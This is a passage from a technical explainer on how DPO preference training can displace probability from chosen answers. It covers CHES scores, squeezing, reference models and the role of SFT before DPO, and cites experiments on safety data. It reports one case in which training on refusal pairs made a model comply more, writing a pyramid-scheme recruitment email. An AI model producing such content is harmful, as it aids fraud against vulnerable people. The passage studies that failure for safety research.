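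Suppose the model is now trained to prefer "No" to "Never". The difference between their scores is $h$, so training can widen the margin only by raising $h$. The DPO loss falls throughout as $h$ rises. The probability of "No" rises at first, to about 36%, before "Yes" overtakes it. When $h$ reaches 1, "Never" has fallen to 2%, as intended, but "No" has also fallen, to 5%, and "Yes" has risen to 94%.

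"No" and "Never" have scores that move in the same direction, so the model can separate them only by moving away from both. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for answers of one token. A language model turns its hidden state into scores with one vector per token, called the token's unembedding. Write $W_z$ for the unembedding of token $z$. The log-probability of the chosen token changes more negatively the larger this sum is:

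$$\langle W_{y_w},W_{y_l}\rangle+\sum_{z\neq y_w,y_l}\pi(z\mid x)\,\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle$$

The part before the summation sign is large when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar unembeddings. The sum is large when other likely tokens lie in the direction $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which is the direction DPO moves the hidden state. These tokens also gain the most probability. In the toy model the unembeddings are −1, −2 and 2, so the direction is $-1-(-2)=+1$, and "Yes", at 2, lies furthest along it.

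That direction may have little to do with the chosen token. For six combinations of model and token pair, Razin and colleagues split it into a part along the chosen token's unembedding and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger in all six. When "No" was preferred over "Never" in Gemma-2B, a small Google model, the perpendicular part had length 3.14 and the part along "No" had length 0.16. Because directions in this space often encode meaning, the large perpendicular part helps explain why an unrelated or opposite word can gain probability.

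They also prove that if training changes only the unembeddings and leaves the hidden state fixed, the chosen token's probability can't fall. Displacement in the single-token case therefore requires the hidden state to change, as it does in the toy model. The theory simplifies real networks by letting training adjust each hidden state independently, and it describes only the direction of change at a given moment, not where a long training run ends.

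### Longer answers and the CHES score

For answers of many tokens, the hidden states along the way matter too. Let $h_k^w$ be the hidden state from which the model predicts the $k$th token of the chosen answer, and $h_k^l$ the same for the rejected answer. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, as

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y_w,y_l)=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^w,\;\sum_{k'}h_{k'}^l\Big\rangle-\Big\|\sum_k h_k^w\Big\|^2$$

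This has the same form as the condition $g_w\cdot g_l>\|g_w\|^2$, with summed hidden states in place of gradients. In the exact expression, each product of two hidden states has its own coefficient between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues found that over 69% of these coefficients were positive on average, and set them all to one. CHES is therefore an approximation, but one can compute it for a whole dataset without any training.

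"Unintentional Unalignment" tested CHES on OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. For each model, it ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by CHES, took five groups of 512 pairs from across the ranking, and trained a separate copy of the model on each group. The higher the group's score, the more the chosen answers' log-probability fell, and in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. Ranking pairs by the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, or by the similarity of their final hidden states, did not predict the falls. Training on two answers that share few words can therefore still lower the probability of the chosen one.

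Length strongly affects CHES. Over 99% of the inner products between hidden states were positive for Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, so extra tokens in the rejected answer usually raise CHES. If all hidden states were the same vector of length one, a chosen answer of $n_w$ tokens and a rejected answer of $n_l$ tokens would have a CHES of $n_w(n_l-n_w)$. This is 10,000 for a chosen answer of 100 tokens and a rejected one of 200, and −20,000 if the lengths are swapped. One of the lowest-scoring pairs for Llama-3-8B had a 508-token crab bisque recipe as the chosen answer and a 16-token stub as the rejected one.

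This could matter for safety data, where the chosen answer is often a short refusal and the rejected one is a long set of instructions. To filter data, Razin and colleagues use a length-normalised version, which averages the hidden states instead of summing them.

Razin and colleagues show that training on one prompt can also lower the probability of the preferred answer to a different prompt, most obviously when that answer is the rejected one for the first prompt. Under some conditions this happens even when the two pairs share no answers, because the hidden states for different prompts tend to point in similar directions.

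### Single-prompt runs, with and without SFT

To rule out conflicts between training examples, Razin and colleagues also trained on one prompt at a time. They ran 100 steps of DPO with $\beta=0.1$, repeated each experiment with ten randomly selected prompts, and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model would say it, and the chosen and rejected answers were single tokens. In the main version, the models first had one epoch of SFT on such answers, while in the other, DPO started directly from the base model.

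The table gives the average largest drop in the chosen token's probability between any two points in training:

| Model | Chosen over rejected | SFT first | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | 0.89 to 0.74 |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | 0.98 to 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | 0.86 to 0.28 |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | 0.46 to 0.36 |
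| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | 0.94 to 0.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | 0.99 to 0.00 |

These drops show that the chosen answer can lose probability without SFT or a large dataset. But they are measured from the answer's peak probability, which may come well after the first step. On the base models, the chosen token mostly ended with a much higher probability than it started with. In OLMo-1B, "Yes" had gained 0.93 by step 100, and "No" had gained 0.86 in the runs that preferred it to "Never". In Llama-3-8B, "Sure" reached 0.99, fell to zero as " certain" replaced it around step 25, and was back near 0.99 at the end. Under Razin and colleagues' definition, which compares the model before and after training, most of these base-model runs did not end in displacement.

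Most of the probability that left the chosen token also went to harmless alternatives, such as the same word with a leading space or a lower-case letter. Gemma-2B was the exception among the base models. When the chosen token was "No" and the rejected one "Never", "Yes" was among the three tokens that gained the most probability after five steps in seven of ten runs, with an average gain of 0.40. By step 25 it was no longer in the top three, and "No" had gained 0.94. The same reversal happened in OLMo-1B after SFT, where "Yes" had gained 0.40 by step 5 and " no" had gained 0.90 by step 25. The shift to the opposite meaning was temporary in these runs, but a training run that stops early could still leave the model in that state.

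### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment is the clearest case of displacement making a model less safe. They used two instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and 435 unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark, 85% of them for training. Each model wrote two answers per prompt, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were always preferred to compliant answers. If both answers were of the same kind, a general reward model chose between them.

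After one epoch of DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. It fell by similar amounts on the test prompts. The average log-probability of the chosen answers dropped by about 48 for Llama and 59 for Gemma. Before training, Llama refused both times it was asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after training.

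The likely cause is that both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts. Such a pair teaches the model to prefer one refusal to another, much like preferring "No" to "Never", and DPO can widen the margin between them by making refusals in general less likely. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model probably didn't teach compliance indirectly by favouring softer refusals. Training only on pairs of compliant answers also lowered the refusal rate, which fits the idea that the problem is the similarity of the two answers, whatever they are about.

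The model itself generated the answers in these pairs, so on-policy data doesn't guarantee safety. A model that already refuses most of the time will mostly produce pairs of refusals. The experiment was small, with about 370 training prompts, and used the highest learning rate that kept training stable, which may have made the effect larger than usual. Razin and colleagues don't claim that DPO generally has this result, and they note that developers have often used it successfully.

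### The squeezing effect

In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) found that lowering the probability of an already unlikely token in the rejected answer mostly raises the probability of the token that was already most likely. They call this the squeezing effect, and use it to explain why running off-policy DPO for too long makes even the desired answers less likely.

Under softmax, a gradient step of size one that reduces a token's log-probability lowers that token's score (its logit) by one minus its probability, and raises every other token's score by that other token's own probability. The most likely of the other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. For example, if four tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.099 and 0.001, one step against the last token changes them to about 0.68, 0.25, 0.07 and 0.0002. The last token had only 0.001 to lose, so nearly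 all of the first token's gain comes from the two in the middle. After five such steps, the first token's probability is about 0.97.

Pushing down the most likely option instead gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 and 0.001, which spreads probability out. This is one reason to expect less squeezing from on-policy pairs, where the model was reasonably likely to write the rejected answer.

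DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which exactly cancels the squeezing at the first token where the two answers differ. The model predicts both tokens there from the same preceding text, so the upward push on the chosen token and the downward push on the rejected one have equal and opposite effects on the scores of all other tokens. After that token, the preceding texts differ. DPO pushes down each later token of the rejected answer, and the chosen answer provides no upward push in the same context to cancel the effect. Because the model uses the same parameters in every context, the resulting sharpening can spread to other contexts.

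Ren and Sutherland's experiments fit this account. DPO lowered the probability of a wide range of answers, including ones unrelated to the prompt, and raised the probability of the answer the model gives when it always picks the most likely next token. But Razin and colleagues argue that squeezing can't fully explain displacement. Ren and Sutherland's mathematical analysis uses single-token answers and a fixed hidden state, and in that setting, as noted above, the chosen answer's probability never falls. The two accounts seem compatible, since hidden-state similarity helps explain when the chosen answer loses probability, and squeezing describes one place where that probability can go.

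Squeezing does more damage the longer the downward push continues. With $\beta=0.1$, the weight $\sigma(-m)$ on that push shrinks slowly, falling from 0.5 to 0.01 only after the gap between the two log-probabilities widens by 46. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that process images as well as text, attributes the problem to "easy negatives", rejected answers that the model already separates well from the chosen ones. It argues that DPO often doesn't reduce the push on them enough.

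Squeezing causes repetition when the most likely next token continues a loop. A model that has just repeated a phrase is often likely to repeat it again, and squeezing makes this even more likely. If the most likely next token is an end-of-sequence token, squeezing would make the model stop more reliably. In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) includes examples of degenerate text alongside his DPO experiments and attributes squeezing to badly applied gradient ascent, meaning updates that raise the loss on rejected text.

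### Margins without a limit

Most datasets contain a single judgement per pair, which the DPO loss fits best by treating the preference as certain. The loss on the pair therefore has no minimum at any finite margin. The fitted reward difference grows without limit, and no fixed $\beta$ is large enough to hold the model near the reference. This would matter less if many judges compared the same two answers. If 77% of them preferred the chosen one, the average loss would be lowest at a margin of 1.2 and would increase beyond it.

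If the rejected answer's probability goes to zero, the margin becomes infinite and the loss on the pair goes to zero, as long as the chosen answer keeps any fixed positive probability, even one in a million. The remaining probability can go to an answer that appears nowhere in the dataset. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024) analyses such solutions. *3D-Properties* (2024) names three effects of this kind: the probability of rejected answers drops drastically, learning degrades into merely suppressing answers, and probability disperses onto unseen answers.

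Setting a finite target for the margin, as IPO does, doesn't by itself stop the probability of the chosen answer from falling. When Razin and colleagues repeated the refusal experiment with IPO, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell even more than under DPO, by about 66 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 73 for Gemma-2B-IT. They set the target gap between the two log-ratios at 50, so a smaller target might have done less harm.

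### Repairs to the loss and to the data

An obvious repair is to penalise any fall in the chosen answer. Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues did this in *Smaug* (2024) with a loss called DPO-Positive, or DPOP:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(m-\beta\lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}\right)\right)$$

The penalty has strength $\lambda$ and applies only while the chosen answer is less probable than it was at the start. With $\lambda=5$ in the two-outcome example, outcome A still has a loss of 0.263 because its chosen answer gained probability. In outcome B, the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 10, which adds a penalty of 5 and raises the loss from 0.263 to about 3.8.

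DPOP's penalty may be too weak for a base model. It keeps the probability of the chosen answer from falling below its starting value, but that value could be extremely low for a refusal. In Manacá's on-policy run, for instance, the penalty would have been inactive on every refusal that gained probability.

Adding the SFT loss on the chosen answer keeps pushing its probability up even after it passes its starting value. Razin and colleagues show that this loss adds a non-negative term, proportional to $\|g_w\|^2$, to the rate of change of the chosen answer's log-probability. In the refusal experiment, it turned the fall in the chosen answers' log-probability into a rise of 29 for Llama and 20 for Gemma, and prevented the drop in refusal rates. This fits the earlier finding that CPO, which contains the same kind of term, worked on Mistral 7B without a separate SFT stage.

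In that experiment, Razin and colleagues also used CHES to filter the data, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding the SFT term did. The log-probability of the chosen answers still fell, by 28 for Llama and 46 for Gemma. The most natural explanation is that the probability went to other refusals. If so, filtering worked by changing where the probability went, and didn't stop the displacement. A falling chosen log-probability is therefore a reason to inspect the model's outputs, but doesn't show on its own that safety has got worse.

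Discarding 95% of the data is a large loss, and in this case it left fewer than 20 pairs. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Razin and colleagues also tried pairs of a clear refusal and a clear non-refusal, written by a range of models and labelled by people. With these pairs, the chosen answers gained probability and refusal rates did not drop. These off-policy pairs therefore did better than on-policy pairs without a clear contrast, although the learning rate was also five times lower.

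More recent work disputes that similar pairs are useless. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback and reports that its method, which uses difficult pairs instead of filtering them out, scored higher on alignment benchmarks than DPOP or DPO with a likelihood term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) likewise argues that an ambiguous pair can contain useful information even if it is unsuitable for a margin-based loss. Neither paper contradicts the refusal experiment, since a pair may improve general answer quality with one loss and damage refusals with another.

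### From these experiments to base models

The direct evidence on base models comes from the single-prompt runs and, apparently, the CHES experiment, for which Razin and colleagues describe no SFT stage. Both show that DPO can lower the probability of chosen answers in a base model, but that it doesn't always do so. In the CHES experiment, chosen answers became more likely in almost all the groups selected by other measures of similarity, though each run lasted only about 16 updates. The refusal experiment used instruction-tuned models, and researchers can't repeat it directly on a base model that hardly ever refuses.

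No one has shown that displacement also causes the rambling described earlier in the DPO-only versions of Mistral and Llama, because the published comparisons don't include the log-probabilities of the chosen answers. The Zephyr sample is a correct answer followed by endless template markers, which does not look like a shift to answers with the opposite meaning.

There are still reasons to expect a base model to be more vulnerable to squeezing. Assistant-style answers written by other models are often improbable for it from the first token to the last, and pushing down improbable text concentrates probability on the most likely token. The weight $\sigma(-m)$ doesn't prevent this at first, because it starts at one half for every pair, even if the rejected answer's log-probability is already −400.

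DPO may be especially likely to lower the probability of the end-of-sequence token. Both answers in a pair normally end with this token, so DPO pushes its probability up after the chosen answer and down after the rejected one. If the model's hidden states at the end of the two answers are similar, these pushes largely cancel, as they do for other shared features. If the hidden states differ, the effect of the downward push depends on which token was most likely after the rejected answer. In an instruction-tuned model that has learned to stop, that is the end-of-sequence token itself, and pushing it down spreads its probability over other tokens. In a base model, the most likely continuation is often more text, such as another question, and squeezing would make it even more likely. This would fit Ethayarajh and colleagues' finding that DPO without SFT made answers much longer, but it is an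 inference that has yet to be tested by tracking the token's probability during such a run.

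## What supervised fine-tuning supplies before DPO

SFT directly trains the features that good and bad answers share, while DPO gives little signal about them. Suppose the gradients of the chosen and rejected answers' log-probabilities are $g_w=s+d_w$ and $g_l=s+d_l$, where $s$ is a shared part that would make any complete, relevant answer more likely, and $d_w$ and $d_l$ are particular to each answer. SFT on the chosen answer moves the model along $s+d_w$. DPO moves it along $g_w-g_l=d_w-d_l$, so $s$ cancels. In a real model the shared parts are similar but not identical, so the cancellation is incomplete. DPO is still a poor way to teach a base model anything that belongs to $s$, which probably includes how to use a chat template, when to hand over to the user and when to stop.

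### The chat template

Some chat templates mark the speakers' turns with ordinary text, such as a heading before the answer. Others use special tokens, which are single vocabulary entries that may never occur in the pretraining text. If a token never occurred there, the base model hasn't learned what it means, and the model's internal representation of it may still be close to random.

In DPO, the markers are part of the prompt, which comes before both answers, and the loss covers only the answers. An update can teach the model to prefer one kind of answer over another after a marker, but it does little to teach the more basic point that a reply to the request should begin there. The likely results are off-topic replies and markers printed in the output, as in the Zephyr sample.

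Menezes and colleagues showed how much a model can depend on a familiar format by testing Manacá with the unfamiliar templates mentioned earlier, whose markers are not special tokens in its tokenizer. In an unfamiliar format, the model answered a question about photosynthesis with a description of a photograph, and one about Brazil's states with a list of computer parts. Even in the trained format, five rewordings of the instruction led to five different wrong answers, so the format didn't supply missing knowledge. The comparison used four questions and a checkpoint from partway through SFT, without DPO, so it illustrates only format dependence.

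### The boundary between user and assistant

A base model that receives a transcript predicts both speakers' turns. In SFT, the model learns to produce an end-of-turn marker after its own answer. When the marker appears, the software running the model stops generating and waits for the user.

Both answers in a preference pair normally end where the assistant's turn ends. When they do, the DPO loss never compares an answer that stops with one that goes on to write the user's next message, so the probability of going on changes only as a side effect. A model trained this way may answer the request and then write both sides of the dialogue, which would fit the invented conversations that Ethayarajh and colleagues saw in DPO-only models. Pairs in which only the rejected answer runs on into a new user turn could teach the model directly where to stop. Public datasets probably contain few such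 pairs, because most of their answers were written by models that already stopped at the end of their turn.

### Learning to stop

SFT raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token after every training answer, whereas DPO also lowers it after rejected ones. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) measured the net effect in Mistral 7B after SFT. Among tokens that appeared at least 100 times in the validation data, DPO lowered the probability of the end-of-sequence token the most. The drop was larger when $\beta$ was smaller, and answers generally became longer. In the best-scoring run, they were 75% longer than before DPO.

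That model remained usable, probably because SFT had already made stopping very likely. Suppose DPO cuts the odds of stopping at the end of a sentence by a factor of ten. A model that previously stopped 95% of the time once its answer was complete would now stop 66% of the time, and often add a sentence or two. A base model that stopped 5% of the time would now stop 0.5% of the time, and write about 190 more sentences on average after completing its answer. The same change in scores would make the SFT model wordier, but would look like collapse in the base model. Liu and colleagues did not train a base model, so this comparison is only an illustration.

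### Appreciable probability on assistant-like answers

Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derived how much one DPO step changes the probability of the chosen answer, rather than its logarithm. The change equals the earlier expression for $\Delta\log\pi(y_w)$ multiplied by $\pi(y_w)$, so it is proportional to the answer's current probability. If a base model gives a refusal a log-probability of −200, even a large relative gain leaves the refusal practically impossible. The margin then improves while the model's output stays the same, much as in Manacá's on-policy run.

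Jian and colleagues also argue for an effect like squeezing, in which the probability DPO removes from an answer tends to go to whatever output is already most likely under the starting model. They tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, by asking it what 11 times 12 is. From 500 sampled answers, they used five correct ones as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected, leaving out the model's most likely output. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, as intended, but it also made the omitted output more likely. The most likely output is usually some kind of reply for an instruction-tuned model, but for a base model it may be another question or the next paragraph of a web page.

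This result comes from one prompt and one small model, and the displacement experiments showed that similarity between hidden states also affects how probability shifts between answers. Jian and colleagues' remedy combines SFT and DPO in a single nested optimisation problem and adds a penalty when the rejected answer's gradient is larger than the chosen one's. The penalty targets the imbalance that lets chosen answers lose probability. Jian and colleagues report gains on reasoning and summarisation, but these tasks do not test safety.

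### What a base reference preserves

The formula for DPO's optimum implies that for any two answers to the same prompt,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\;e^{(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, the optimal model keeps the reference model's ratio of their probabilities, whatever $\beta$ is. Suppose a base model that has just given a good answer stops 1% of the time and otherwise adds another question. If both outcomes have the same reward, the optimal model also adds a question 99% of the time. If the reward for stopping is 1.2 higher and $\beta=0.1$, the ratio shifts by a factor of about 160,000 and the optimal model almost always stops. With a base reference, the model therefore continues text as a web page would, except where the preferences favour something else. With an SFT reference,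 it keeps the habits of an assistant instead.

In practice, DPO training keeps the model close to the reference model less strictly than the formula suggests, because probability can move to answers outside the preference pairs. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible answers and one preference pair, in which the first answer is preferred to the second. A model that gives the third answer 90% of the time can still minimise the DPO loss, even though the reference model never gives that answer. The KL penalty in the original objective would rule that model out.

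In the DPO gradient, the reference model affects only the weight $\sigma(-m)$, which scales each pair's contribution. The direction of that contribution comes from the model being trained. Giving a base model an instruction-tuned reference would therefore change which pairs are weighted most heavily and for how long, and the margins would no longer start at zero. It would not teach the base model to stop or follow a template. A better reference is not a substitute for SFT, because SFT changes the model's own parameters.

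### How strongly to hold the model to its reference

Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral model and a Llama-2-7B model, both after SFT, on UltraFeedback with different values of $\beta$. The scores are win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length:

| $\beta$ | Mistral 7B after SFT | Llama-2-7B after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 7.57 | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 |
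| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate output |

Both models did best with a $\beta$ well below the usual 0.1, but got worse when it was lowered a little further. Before DPO, the Mistral model gave the chosen answer the higher raw probability in only 43.5% of validation pairs. DPO raised this to 49.5% with $\beta=0.1$ and to 70.4% with $\beta=0.005$, but the model's answers were worse at the lowest setting. Reordering the raw probabilities requires a weak constraint (a low $\beta$), which also produces extreme changes to a few tokens. Liu and colleagues think those changes make the model unstable.

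A base model probably has further to move, so it may need a smaller $\beta$ or longer training to show any effect, and either change brings it closer to degeneration. The range of settings that affect the model without ruining its output may be narrow. Testing this would require repeating Liu and colleagues' sweep on a base model.

Removing the reference model altogether did not help. With the raw log-probability as the reward and the rest of the loss unchanged, the Mistral model scored 12.84 at best, and its answers were about twice as long as those from the best DPO run.

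Liu and colleagues also tried stronger models as the reference. The Mistral model's best score rose from 16.25 to 20.25 with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as the reference, but fell to 15.37 with the much larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The Llama-2 model's best score rose slightly with the Llama-3 reference, from 10.46 to 11.17. With the Mistral reference, its score fell to 7.85, lower than before DPO, and its output degenerated at every $\beta$ of 0.1 or less. They conclude that a stronger reference helps only when it is similar enough to the model being trained. However, they have no measure of similarity that would predict this in advance, and two starting models are too few to generalise from with confidence.

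### Pairs that the reference ranks wrongly

The reference can also make training ease off too early on pairs where it gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call this premature satisfaction. Suppose $\beta=1$, the chosen answer starts 3 units of log-probability behind the rejected one, and training narrows the gap to 1. The rejected answer is still more probable, but the model has improved on the reference by 2 units, so the weight on the pair has already dropped from 0.5 to 0.12.

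Larger gaps make this worse. Suppose a base model's log-probability for a refusal is 100 nats below that for a compliant answer, and $\beta=0.1$. The pair's gradient weight falls to 1% once the gap has narrowed to 54 nats, so the pair has little further effect on training even though the refusal is still $e^{54}$ times less likely than the compliant answer.

SFT reduces the number of pairs in which the reference model favours the rejected answer, but it doesn't eliminate them. Yuan and colleagues computed the log-probability gap between chosen and rejected answers on UltraFeedback for three versions of Llama-3-8B: the base model, the SFT model, and the SFT model further trained with SimPO. Stronger references ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but the SimPO model still got about 45% wrong. Some of these errors probably reflect length, because the calculation sums log-probabilities over all tokens,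 which tends to give longer chosen answers lower totals.

Yuan and colleagues' fix, HyPO, treats the reference model as neutral on pairs it ranks wrongly, so the training signal stays strong until the model's own probabilities are in the right order. In a comparison from the same SFT checkpoint, HyPO ranked 60.4% of held-out pairs correctly by raw probability, against 55.9% for DPO, and its answers won 55.9% of direct comparisons. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that HyPO may amplify the error when a label is wrong and the reference is right.

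The HyPO results labelled "Base" come from base models that had already been through SFT, not from untouched ones. This labelling convention can mislead anyone looking for evidence about base models. On the pair with a gap of 100, HyPO would start with a weight of almost 1 instead of 0.5 and keep it there until most of the gap had closed. That might finally make the refusal likely, but it would also push down improbable text for longer, which is the condition for squeezing.

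### The gap between the model and the preference data

Xu and colleagues tested how the starting model affects safety training. They used SafeRLHF, a dataset whose pairs carry separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They treated the more helpful answer as preferred when both answers in a pair were safe, and the safer answer as preferred otherwise. They began with Llama-2-7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. In some runs they added SFT on SafeRLHF's safe answers before DPO, which brought the model closer to the text in the pairs. They scored the results with separate models not used in training. Helpfulness scores are relative to a model released with the dataset, and higher is better.

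| Training of Llama-2-7B | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| SFT on Alpaca, then DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| SFT on Alpaca, SFT on safe answers, then DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |

The extra SFT raised the safety rate after DPO by 16.4 points and recovered much of the lost helpfulness. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a smaller gap between the model's outputs and the preference data. But imitating safe answers can make a model safer on its own, and the comparison omits the model after the extra SFT alone. Elsewhere they list an SFT version of Llama-2-7B with a safety rate of 52.1%. If that is the same checkpoint, DPO added about 20 points after the extra SFT and 14 without it, so the extra SFT made DPO itself more effective,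 but this accounts for only about 6 of the 16.4 points.

Removing pairs whose answers had the same safety label added another 24 points, more than the extra SFT did. A poor result from the first DPO run could therefore have come from the starting model, the choice of pairs or both. All these runs started from an instruction-tuned model. A base model's outputs are even less like the answers in SafeRLHF, so the mismatch would probably hurt its results more.

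Their programming experiment shows that SFT before DPO doesn't always prevent collapse. They trained CodeLlama-34B on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competition problems. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems after SFT but none after one epoch of DPO, when much of its output was meaningless code. The dataset marks programs as correct or incorrect, so mistaken preferences are an unlikely cause. One possible cause is the difference between the dataset's programs and the model's own, but the experiment does not isolate its effect.

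### On-policy pairs as a remedy

Xu and colleagues used an iterative form of DPO that collects data from the model instead of moving the model towards existing data. The model with the extra SFT generated new answers, a learned reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs. Each round started from the latest model and used it as the reference. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.7% after two, although helpfulness stayed near −3.

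Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) make the general case for this approach in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They compared training methods on simple choice problems, synthetic language tasks and full-scale preference datasets. Sampling from the current model helped most when the best answers were unlikely under the reference model, because each round made better answers more likely and still better ones could then appear in the next round's samples. Losses that lower the probability of bad answers, such as DPO's, gave a separate benefit. When the best answers were already likely, supervised training on fixed data could be enough.

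On-policy sampling can only promote answers the model produces, which is a problem for a base model that rarely refuses, even though such a model seems to fit the case where this sampling should help most. If a base model refuses one harmful request in a thousand, 16 samples have a 1.6% chance of including a refusal, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 samples. Without a refusal among the samples, the preference pair consists of two harmful or incoherent answers. Tajwar and colleagues describe a setting where SFT on good answers comes before preference training, which makes useful samples easier to find.

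Xu and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty on APPS, another programming benchmark. For many problems the model produced no correct program in five attempts, so for those they used the dataset's solution as the chosen answer. Iterative DPO did not improve on SFT at any of the three model sizes they tried, even though running the programs against test cases gave almost perfect labels.

Recent base models still produce poor material for preference pairs. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, note that raw base outputs may ignore the instruction, use a style unlike an assistant's or contain unsafe content. In their tests of Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the base versions satisfied 9–35% of prompts with checkable instructions, such as a word limit, while the instruction-tuned versions satisfied 74–82%. The base versions also gave harmful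 completions for 41–55% of harmful requests, compared with 4–23% for the tuned versions. The remaining base outputs were not necessarily refusals, since a rambling answer also fails to carry out the request.

Samuel and colleagues wanted to use base model outputs for their variety. Their method, ReDiPO, has the instruction-tuned model rewrite each output while keeping its topic, then filters the results for safety and quality. In a small human check, the rewriting fully or partly preserved the topic in 70% to 93% of cases, depending on the model. They then ran DPO on the instruction-tuned model. If someone trained the base model instead, rewriting would bring back part of the original problem, because the base model would no longer be likely to write the rewritten answers itself.

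### Merging SFT with preference training

ORPO, or odds ratio preference optimisation, which Hong, Lee and Thorne introduced in 2024, does both jobs in one stage. Let $p(y)$ be the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to an answer's tokens. The loss on a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ORPO}}=-\log p(y_w)-\lambda\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)/(1-p(y_w))}{p(y_l)/(1-p(y_l))}\right)$$

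The term $-\log p(y_w)$ is the SFT loss on the chosen answer. The other term, weighted by $\lambda$, compares the odds of the chosen and rejected answers. If $p$ is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, their odds are 1 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 4. The comparison term is then $-\log 0.8$, or about 0.22, before weighting by $\lambda$.

ORPO's SFT term restores the shared part $s$ that DPO cancels. It trains the model to reply after the template's markers and to produce the end-of-sequence token, even when the rejected answer does both equally well. ORPO also has no reference model, so it does not keep the trained model close to a base model's behaviour. It still needs chosen answers worth imitating, and enough of them to teach general instruction-following.

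Liu and colleagues cite an AlpacaEval 2 score of 14.7 for ORPO in a setting comparable to their Mistral runs. The released Zephyr model, trained with SFT and then DPO at $\beta=0.1$, scored 13.42, and Liu and colleagues reached 16.25 by tuning $\beta$. These scores measure instruction-following, so they don't show whether ORPO can teach a base model to refuse.

Adding an SFT term to DPO seems to help less once a model has already had SFT. When Yuan and colleagues tried this on a Llama-3-8B model after SFT, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose only from 24.3 to 26.1. The share of pairs the model ranked correctly by raw probability barely changed, from 55.9% to 56.3%.

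## Whether base models already distinguish safe from unsafe answers

A base model could distinguish safe from unsafe answers in four ways. It could assign a higher probability to safe answers. Its hidden states could differ between safe and unsafe text, whether or not the difference affects its output. It could correctly classify answers as safe or unsafe when prompted. Or it could respond safely to harmful requests by default. Claims that a base model "knows" or "prefers" what is safe are usually based on evidence for only one of these.

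### One harmful request, four tests

Suppose someone asks a base model how to break into a neighbour's house without leaving traces. A researcher takes two possible answers, a one-sentence refusal and a page of burglary advice, and gets these invented results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Log-probability of each answer | −25 for the refusal, −400 for the advice |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | Tells the two answers apart |
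| Asking the model whether the advice is safe | "Yes" |
| Sampling 100 replies to the request | 4 refusals, 55 with burglary advice, 41 off-topic |

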